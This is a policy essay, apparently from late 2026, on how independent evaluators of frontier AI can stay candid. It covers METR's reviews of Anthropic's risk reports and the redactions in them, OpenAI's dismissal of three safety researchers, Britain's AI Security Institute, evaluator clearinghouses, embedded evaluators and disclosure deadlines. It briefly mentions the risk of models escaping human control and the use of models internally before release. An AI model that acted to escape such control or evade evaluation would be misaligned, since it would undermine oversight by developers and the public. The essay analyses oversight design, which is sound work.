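Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have blocked its publication. They reported that Anthropic removed nothing, that none of their conclusions changed during its review, and that they made only small changes to wording and method in response to its comments.

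A review's statement that its conclusions were unchanged is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show whether companies vetoed others. If evaluators write 12 reviews, half of them favourable, and companies block half of the critical ones, the public sees six favourable reviews and three critical ones. It concludes that two thirds of the verdicts were favourable, when only half were. Every published review could still truthfully state that its conclusions were unchanged. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews were never published.

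The terms were better in November, when Anthropic could remove non-public information but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended on the missing material. The same table also shows why nothing was removed in October. Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as relatively lightweight, had seen only the risk report, so they had less material that could be redacted than evaluators with more access.

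### Criticism that did not cost METR its access

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. One part covers the danger that AI could automate research, including AI research.

METR (2026) bluntly criticised that part of the February report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating it completely.

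METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published a softer, updated review alongside the harsher original and recommended that readers rely on the original. This suggests that METR was not anxious to please Anthropic.

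Anthropic gave METR more access after this, which suggests it did not punish METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and set out criteria for evaluators, such as holding no shares in the company they assess.

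One company's behaviour over a few months cannot prove that assessors can safely criticise the companies they test. Anthropic had recently publicly committed to stronger outside assessment, so dropping a critic would have looked bad, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. But the episode fits the idea that an assessed party may value a critic's credibility more than its leniency. S&P's clients had less reason to do so when they paid for their bond ratings.

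### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

METR published the results on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement readers can see is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

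In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns in a notice above the findings that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

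Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. If the danger is that AI progresses too quickly, publishing details of how a company trains models faster could add to it by helping rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was only valuable to the company. Anthropic did not use its rights to withhold the main finding, which was uncomfortable for a company that warns about this kind of acceleration.

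The redactions did the most harm on the most important questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which will largely determine whether AI research keeps speeding up. METR's staff also found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from trying.

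Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a general version of this complaint in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. Without agreed standards, a private check is one group's judgement, and others cannot learn from it or correct it.

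The redactions also came up in the House of Commons, where Byrne mentioned them to Burnham and asked whether the companies would accept his principles. The prime minister replied that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry wanted intervention, but he did not address the redactions.

### Was METR's finding unwelcome?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious. He says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic". He also notes that Anthropic was about to go public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

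"Commissioned" suggests payment, and METR took none. The point about timing is stronger. It is alarming to a safety researcher that a company's AI is doubling the speed of the company's progress, but it may be very good news to an investor. The headline figure was therefore partly unwelcome to Anthropic and partly very welcome, which makes it a poor test of candour. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think the figure came from the evidence.

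METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test, because it concerned the company's honesty. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold that depends on how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

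The public sentence was defensible as worded, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company itself had. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

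This comparison is much like Lurie's with the FDA's rejection letters. METR could make it because it was close enough to have read the private report and independent enough to publish an unflattering result. A fully detached critic would have seen only the public sentence.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in its reviews of both the February and the August reports, though it criticised the reasoning or the presentation each time. That may be because Anthropic was right, or because METR felt freer to criticise the reasoning than to reject the conclusion. Two cases are too few to tell which. A review that contradicted a company's conclusion outright, and appeared before the company released the model, would be much more informative.

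### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need insiders who will tell them where to look. METR has worked this way with several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions.

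On 9 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

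Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules about what staff may tell them, because the same conversation could reveal a safety concern or a trade secret, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for thinking that someone broke those rules. But if staff are unsure what the rules allow, the cautious ones will say much less than they could. Employees who believe that three colleagues lost their jobs for talking too freely to METR will also be less candid, whatever the investigation found.

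This would not put any pressure on METR's own staff. In the small model, it would leave k and m unchanged but damage t, the belief that the evaluators start from. They would still report honestly what they knew, but they would know less. METR could also miss the change, because an evaluator inside a company has no way to count the things that people decide not to mention. The American health agencies similarly took an absence of complaints to mean that nobody was interfering.

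## What does the evidence imply for the design of AI evaluation bodies?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fields where assessors can access what they assess. Auditors in Gujarat could inspect factory chimneys, and every government's deficit eventually becomes public. An AI company can keep a model on its own servers and choose who has access to it. That difference, along with a few smaller ones, limits what we can infer about AI from the earlier results.

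### How far the earlier results transfer

Britain's AI Security Institute has had trouble getting access to models since its early days. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026 the obstacle was the White House, which, Politico reported, had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). More independence from British ministers would not have prevented either problem.

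Experts are also scarce. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, recently compared the institute's £80 million with worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is £1 for every £25,000 or more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has recruited very well despite paying less than companies do, but its staff can always leave for a higher salary.

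People move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate their models. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was at Apollo Research in 2025. Similar overlaps occur at public bodies that do not test models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained about one in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

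The drug committees offer some guidance. Only advisers with ties to a single company showed a clear tendency to vote in its favor, and the committees lost expertise when Congress restricted waivers. Few companies build frontier models, so most ties in AI are close to exclusive. Barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Barring evaluators from owning developers' shares would exclude much less expertise, since people can sell their shares.

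Developers replace their best models every few months, so findings soon go out of date and an evaluator cannot build a long record on one model the way a fiscal watchdog can on one economy. But outsiders can check some AI findings much faster than they can check a growth forecast. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts, when the true rate is 30%. If the developer and an outside evaluator each ran the task about 150 times, the gap between their results would be about twice its standard error, which is enough to raise suspicion. Those runs might take a few days, whereas exposing a half-point bias in a yearly growth forecast took about 36 years in the earlier example.

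The comparison works only if both sides give the model the same instructions and tools, and only for things that a test can measure. Whether a company could keep control of a much stronger model is a matter of judgement. Evaluators who measure what a model can do are therefore roughly like Gujarat's auditors, and the lessons about payment and repeat checks should apply to them. When they judge whether a company's safety plans are good enough, they are more like a scientific committee, and the evidence on such committees is weaker.

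Some AI findings are also dangerous to publish. A precise account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help others make one. The nearest parallel is a central bank's warning about a weak bank, which can start a run. In both cases the danger is a good reason to keep quiet, so it is also a believable excuse for a body that wants to keep quiet for other reasons.

### Should the British institute be at arm's length?

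The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned an AI bill that would have turned the institute into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. More than two years later Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the institute is still a team inside its ministry.

The best argument for giving an institute its own statute is that an order in June 2026 stopped the American centre from publishing its evaluations. A statute would make the institute harder to silence, and a minister could not change its remit by announcement, the way Peter Kyle did in 2025.

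Evidence from other bodies suggests that making the institute legally independent of ministers would help only a little. In Hanretty and Koop's study, a large increase in legal protection went with a small increase in actual independence. Members of Hungary's Fiscal Council had nine-year terms, but the council lost its staff when the government cut its funding. A minister who could no longer direct the institute would also have more reason to choose its head carefully, as Ennser-Jedenastik found with regulators. Legal independence would not reduce the institute's dependence on companies for access.

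There is also a good case for staying inside government, partly because it brings influence. The directors' November letter reached the prime minister on a Sunday and shaped what he told MPs the next day. Few arm's-length bodies get so close to a decision. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

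Another part is secret intelligence. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider security services. Evaluators who know what attackers are trying to do can test for it, and a company may not be able to do this. According to the transcript posted by Byrne, Burnham told MPs that the cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Officials can also act on a warning the same day, without negotiating what they may share.

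Access to intelligence is a weaker reason than it looks for keeping an AI evaluation body inside government. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation works outside government but sees secret material, and ministers must lay the reviewer's reports before Parliament. An arm's-length institute could have the same clearances. It would find it harder to replace the influence that comes from being inside government, although the November letter is evidence of that influence only for a message the prime minister wanted to hear.

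A less obvious danger of staying inside government is that the government keeps finding other jobs for the institute. Burnham has offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support a British industry of private testing firms, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They concede that this would need a wider mandate. A wider mandate can bring conflicts, like the one between food safety and farming in the ministry that handled BSE. An institute that promoted testing firms would find it awkward to report that their tests do not work.

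Two narrower protections would probably do more for the institute's candour than a new legal status. It could have the right to publish its reports when it sees fit, as the Migration Advisory Committee does, and a budget fixed for several years. Neither would require moving it out of the ministry. A future government could withdraw both, but it would have to do so publicly.

### Legal access and a separate regulator

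Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out a more ambitious plan on 18 November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British rules on AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports, any power to halt a release, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee wants a legal right of access and a regulator separate from the institute. The MPs praise the institute but stress that it "is not a regulator". They point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

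Evidence from fiscal forecasting supports a right of access for evaluators, since the European Commission's economists seem to have picked up finance ministries' optimism by relying on their numbers. But a right of access is not enough by itself. The OBR has one, and the Treasury still did not tell it everything. An evaluator cannot ask for a test result it does not know exists, so the committee's proposals on whistleblowers may matter as much as the right of access.

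Separating the regulator from the testers is also sensible. A regulator who has approved a model has a reason not to find fault with it later, while an institute that only tests has no such decision to defend. Central bankers may have had a similar reason not to criticize their own bond buying. Companies may also speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine them, just as some governments withheld data from the IMF when they feared it would reach the public.

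The drawback of having two bodies is that both would need the same few experts, and the regulator would probably get the weaker ones. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. A frontier AI regulator could become another uncoordinated regulator.

The government's main objection to a testing law is that Britain could lose access to the leading models, including those it needs for defence, if it legislated alone, because American and Chinese companies build them. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument when he rejected such a law on 6 December. The day before, Metreweli had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release, comparing this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

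There is little evidence on whether regulation would drive AI companies out of a country. The EU has legal powers over developers and the leading American companies still sell there, although some have launched products later in Europe than elsewhere. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving. A short, cheap test that runs alongside the developer's own tests would be much less likely to drive companies away than a licence that takes months.

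Relying on goodwill also has drawbacks, as the White House's request showed. A British law would not have solved that problem, because the companies would have had to choose between two governments. Such a law would help with a reluctant company but do little if the reluctance came from Washington. This is the best argument for the British government's preferred route, an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to reach through its G20 presidency in 2027.

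The drawback is that access stays voluntary in the meantime, and negotiations can fail. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne in September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers could pass a law now and bring it into force once enough other countries had similar laws. Companies would then know that refusing voluntary tests might lead to compulsory ones sooner.

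### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The closest American proposal to the Gujarat reform comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, objects that companies either test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits itself, and fund them with fees from companies that opt in.

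The Gujarat trial is good evidence for assigning auditors and paying them centrally. It is not evidence for accreditation, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they produced unreliable reports. The trial also included repeat checks, so it can't show that assignment and central payment would have worked without them. A clearinghouse should therefore set aside money for a second team to repeat some of the tests.

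Garcia and Siegel Singh want government oversight of the auditors because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to do the work independently. They cite *Loper Bright*, which stopped courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the White House could influence who ran it and which auditors it accredited, and the administration has already stopped its own AI testers from publishing. The plan would reduce the pressure on auditors from AI companies but might expose them to more from the government.

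Voluntary fees also let a company that expects an embarrassing result stay out, so the clearinghouse might mostly audit the companies that need it least. Congress could reduce this problem by letting federal agencies buy models only from companies that take part.

The market may also be too small for random assignment to be enough. If only three firms can test a model's knowledge of biology, a lottery still removes the reward for leniency, because a lenient firm is no more likely to get the next job. But three firms that share staff, methods and former employers could all make the same mistake, and having one firm recheck another's work would not reveal it.

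Accreditation could make this worse if it required every auditor to use the same approved tests. As Ajeya Cotra has objected, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would escape human control. Minimum standards for conflicts of interest and record-keeping are easier to write than standards for the tests.

Anthropic's proposed rules for the industry, as The Decoder describes them, would require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would discourage "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient one. Hiring an evaluator itself creates a financial tie, so the evaluator's independence would depend mostly on the assignment system.

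Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea follows a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

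In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. An industry body would have the money and the expertise. Rival companies have some reason to expose each other's faults, but just as much reason to overlook faults they share. Credit rating agencies also competed with each other, yet S&P's grades rose after it began charging the companies it rated.

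### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Burnham's four principles also include independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs".

Supporters of embedding can point to METR's work at Anthropic, where evaluators who had read the company's private report noticed that the public version sounded more confident. Embedded evaluators can also see how a company uses a model before outsiders have heard of the model. In the small model, embedding improves t, the belief evaluators start from, more than any other proposal.

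It may also raise m, the weight on pleasing the company. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. Like the IMF evaluators' evidence on fear, this evidence came from interviews after a disaster, so it may exaggerate the problem. But the IMF's economists, who were only visitors, also deferred to the central banks that knew more than they did.

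The evaluators' employer could prevent some of this by moving them between companies every year or two and banning them from taking a job at a company for about a year after examining it. Gujarat's rules required a similar rotation of audit firms every three years. Both rules would make recruitment harder, and evaluators who rotate would need time to understand each new company's systems.

Access to a laboratory also doesn't guarantee the right to publish. METR had the best access of any outside evaluator, and Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. If all the knowledgeable evaluators worked inside companies under confidentiality agreements, outsiders could end up with better-founded conclusions but less ability to check them. Without a law guaranteeing access, a company can also ask evaluators to leave when it chooses, so embedding them gives it more power over its critics.

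### Outside testing under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for the most serious risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

The code lets a company skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked properly for a suitable evaluator and not found one. The second exception is realistic because few evaluators exist, but it weakens the rule most where a test needs the rarest skills. It also gives companies little reason to help new evaluators grow.

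The developer chooses and normally pays the evaluator, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Commission receives the developer's safety report, as Gujarat's board received its reports, but it can also question the report and has legal powers. This could work well if the Commission had enough specialists to read the reports sceptically.

The public sees much less, because developers publish only a summary, where necessary, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. One advantage of the code is that it already exists, and the EU could improve it without a new law by asking for evaluators to be assigned at random or by publishing a list of the tests that companies skipped and why.

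### Who may cut what, and by when

All these proposals depend on what happens to a finding after an evaluator writes it. METR's right to disclose what Anthropic removed from the November assessment is the best starting point. But Anthropic could still decide what to cut, whether a passage was dangerous or only commercially valuable.

A better rule would treat removals on grounds of danger differently from removals on commercial grounds. The first kind would need agreement from someone other than the developer, such as security officials or a small panel with clearance. The second could expire after, say, six months, since a training secret loses value as competitors catch up. Officials would have their own reasons to overuse the danger category, so each removal should carry a public label with its category and a note on whether any conclusion depends on the removed material.

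Deadlines matter because models are replaced quickly. If a new model arrives after 150 days and a company can hold back a report for 90, the public lacks the report for 60% of the time before the model is replaced. A five-year delay, like the Fed's for its transcripts, would make an AI finding useless for any decision, though historians could still use it. Companies do not need months to check a report. METR's November assessment came out a week after its staff finished their work at Anthropic.

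Computer security offers a tested model for handling findings that are dangerous to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025 it has also named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without explaining the problem. An AI evaluator could likewise publish a short notice within days and a full report within three months. The comparison is imperfect because a software maker can usually repair a flaw, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has let people download it.

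If evaluators had to list each review in a public register when they began it, readers would know how many reviews had never been published and could take that into account. This is the easiest change in this section to recommend, because it would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets.

A duty to publish can also make experts more guarded, as it did at the IMF and the Fed. The duty should therefore cover the finding and the evidence for it, while evaluators' drafts and arguments stay private for some years.

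### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a week. Evaluators find that in 12 of 40 attempts, the model helps an amateur complete a step in making a dangerous virus, while earlier models always failed to do so. The developer thinks a filter on the model's answers will solve the problem, but nobody has tested the filter.

If the developer pays the evaluator, its engineers can start fixing a problem the day the evaluator reports it, sooner than under any other arrangement. But the developer also owns the report, so it can release the model on time and either describe the finding as a problem it has fixed or not mention it.

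The evaluator may also soften the report. Suppose an evaluator privately rates the danger at 8 out of 10, the developer would like to hear 4, and the developer's policy is to postpone release at 7 or more. An evaluator who cares equally about accuracy and pleasing the developer reports (8 + 4) / 2 = 6, and the release goes ahead. If a clearinghouse chose and paid the evaluator, and this cut the weight on pleasing the developer to a quarter of the weight on accuracy, the evaluator would report (8 + 0.25 × 4) / 1.25 = 7.2, and the policy would require a delay. Modest softening does the most harm when the true rating is just above a threshold.

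In a ministry directorate such as the British institute, the minister and the intelligence agencies could know by Monday night. The minister can telephone the company's chief executive. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday before he addressed MPs. Officials can alert the police and warn laboratories that sell genetic material. But without a law, the minister cannot stop the release, and the company can refuse a retest or withhold its next model.

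The minister also decides whether the public hears anything. Because national security is a legitimate reason for silence in this case, a minister who only wanted to protect a trade deal or an investment could cite it and nobody outside could tell.

A statutory body with a duty to publish would have to issue a notice by, say, Wednesday that the model had failed a test for biological misuse and that the developer was working on a fix. Officials with clearance would get the details, and a redacted version would be published later. The developer could ask a court to block the notice, and the law would probably let a minister postpone it on security grounds, but either step would leave a record.

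| | Who hears first | Who can delay it | Who can redact it | Who can bury it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator paid by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by keeping the report private |
| Ministry directorate | Officials and the minister, usually with the developer | The minister, or the developer by refusing a retest | Officials, with nobody checking | The minister, by not publishing |
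| Statutory body with a duty to publish | The body, then the developer | A court, or a minister using a recorded power | The body, after hearing the developer and security officials | Nobody in secret, unless the body's own staff leave it out |

The last arrangement makes the body hardest to silence, but it has drawbacks. If the 12 successes in 40 came from a badly designed test, the body would have alarmed the public and damaged a company without good reason. Its staff might become wary of registering doubtful results. If the developer released the model anyway, would-be attackers would learn from the notice where to look. The body would also need the legal power to postpone a release, because publishing does not give it that power. A ministry directorate would still be better placed to warn the police.

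A law could combine these arrangements by requiring evaluators, whoever pays them, to send a serious finding to the developer, the directorate and the statutory body at the same time. The engineers could still start on the filter on Monday afternoon, the intelligence agencies would still have their warning that night, and no single recipient could suppress the finding.

Even this would come late. Developers use their most advanced models internally before they release them, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) emphasises, so employees and automated systems may have had this one for weeks or months. A delayed release would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not protect anyone from theft of the model or from what the model did inside the company. The Commons committee lists controls on internal use among its ten gaps. If lawmakers accept that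 point, evaluators should get access when a company starts to use a model internally, and the deadline for reporting a dangerous finding should run from the day of the finding, whatever the release date.
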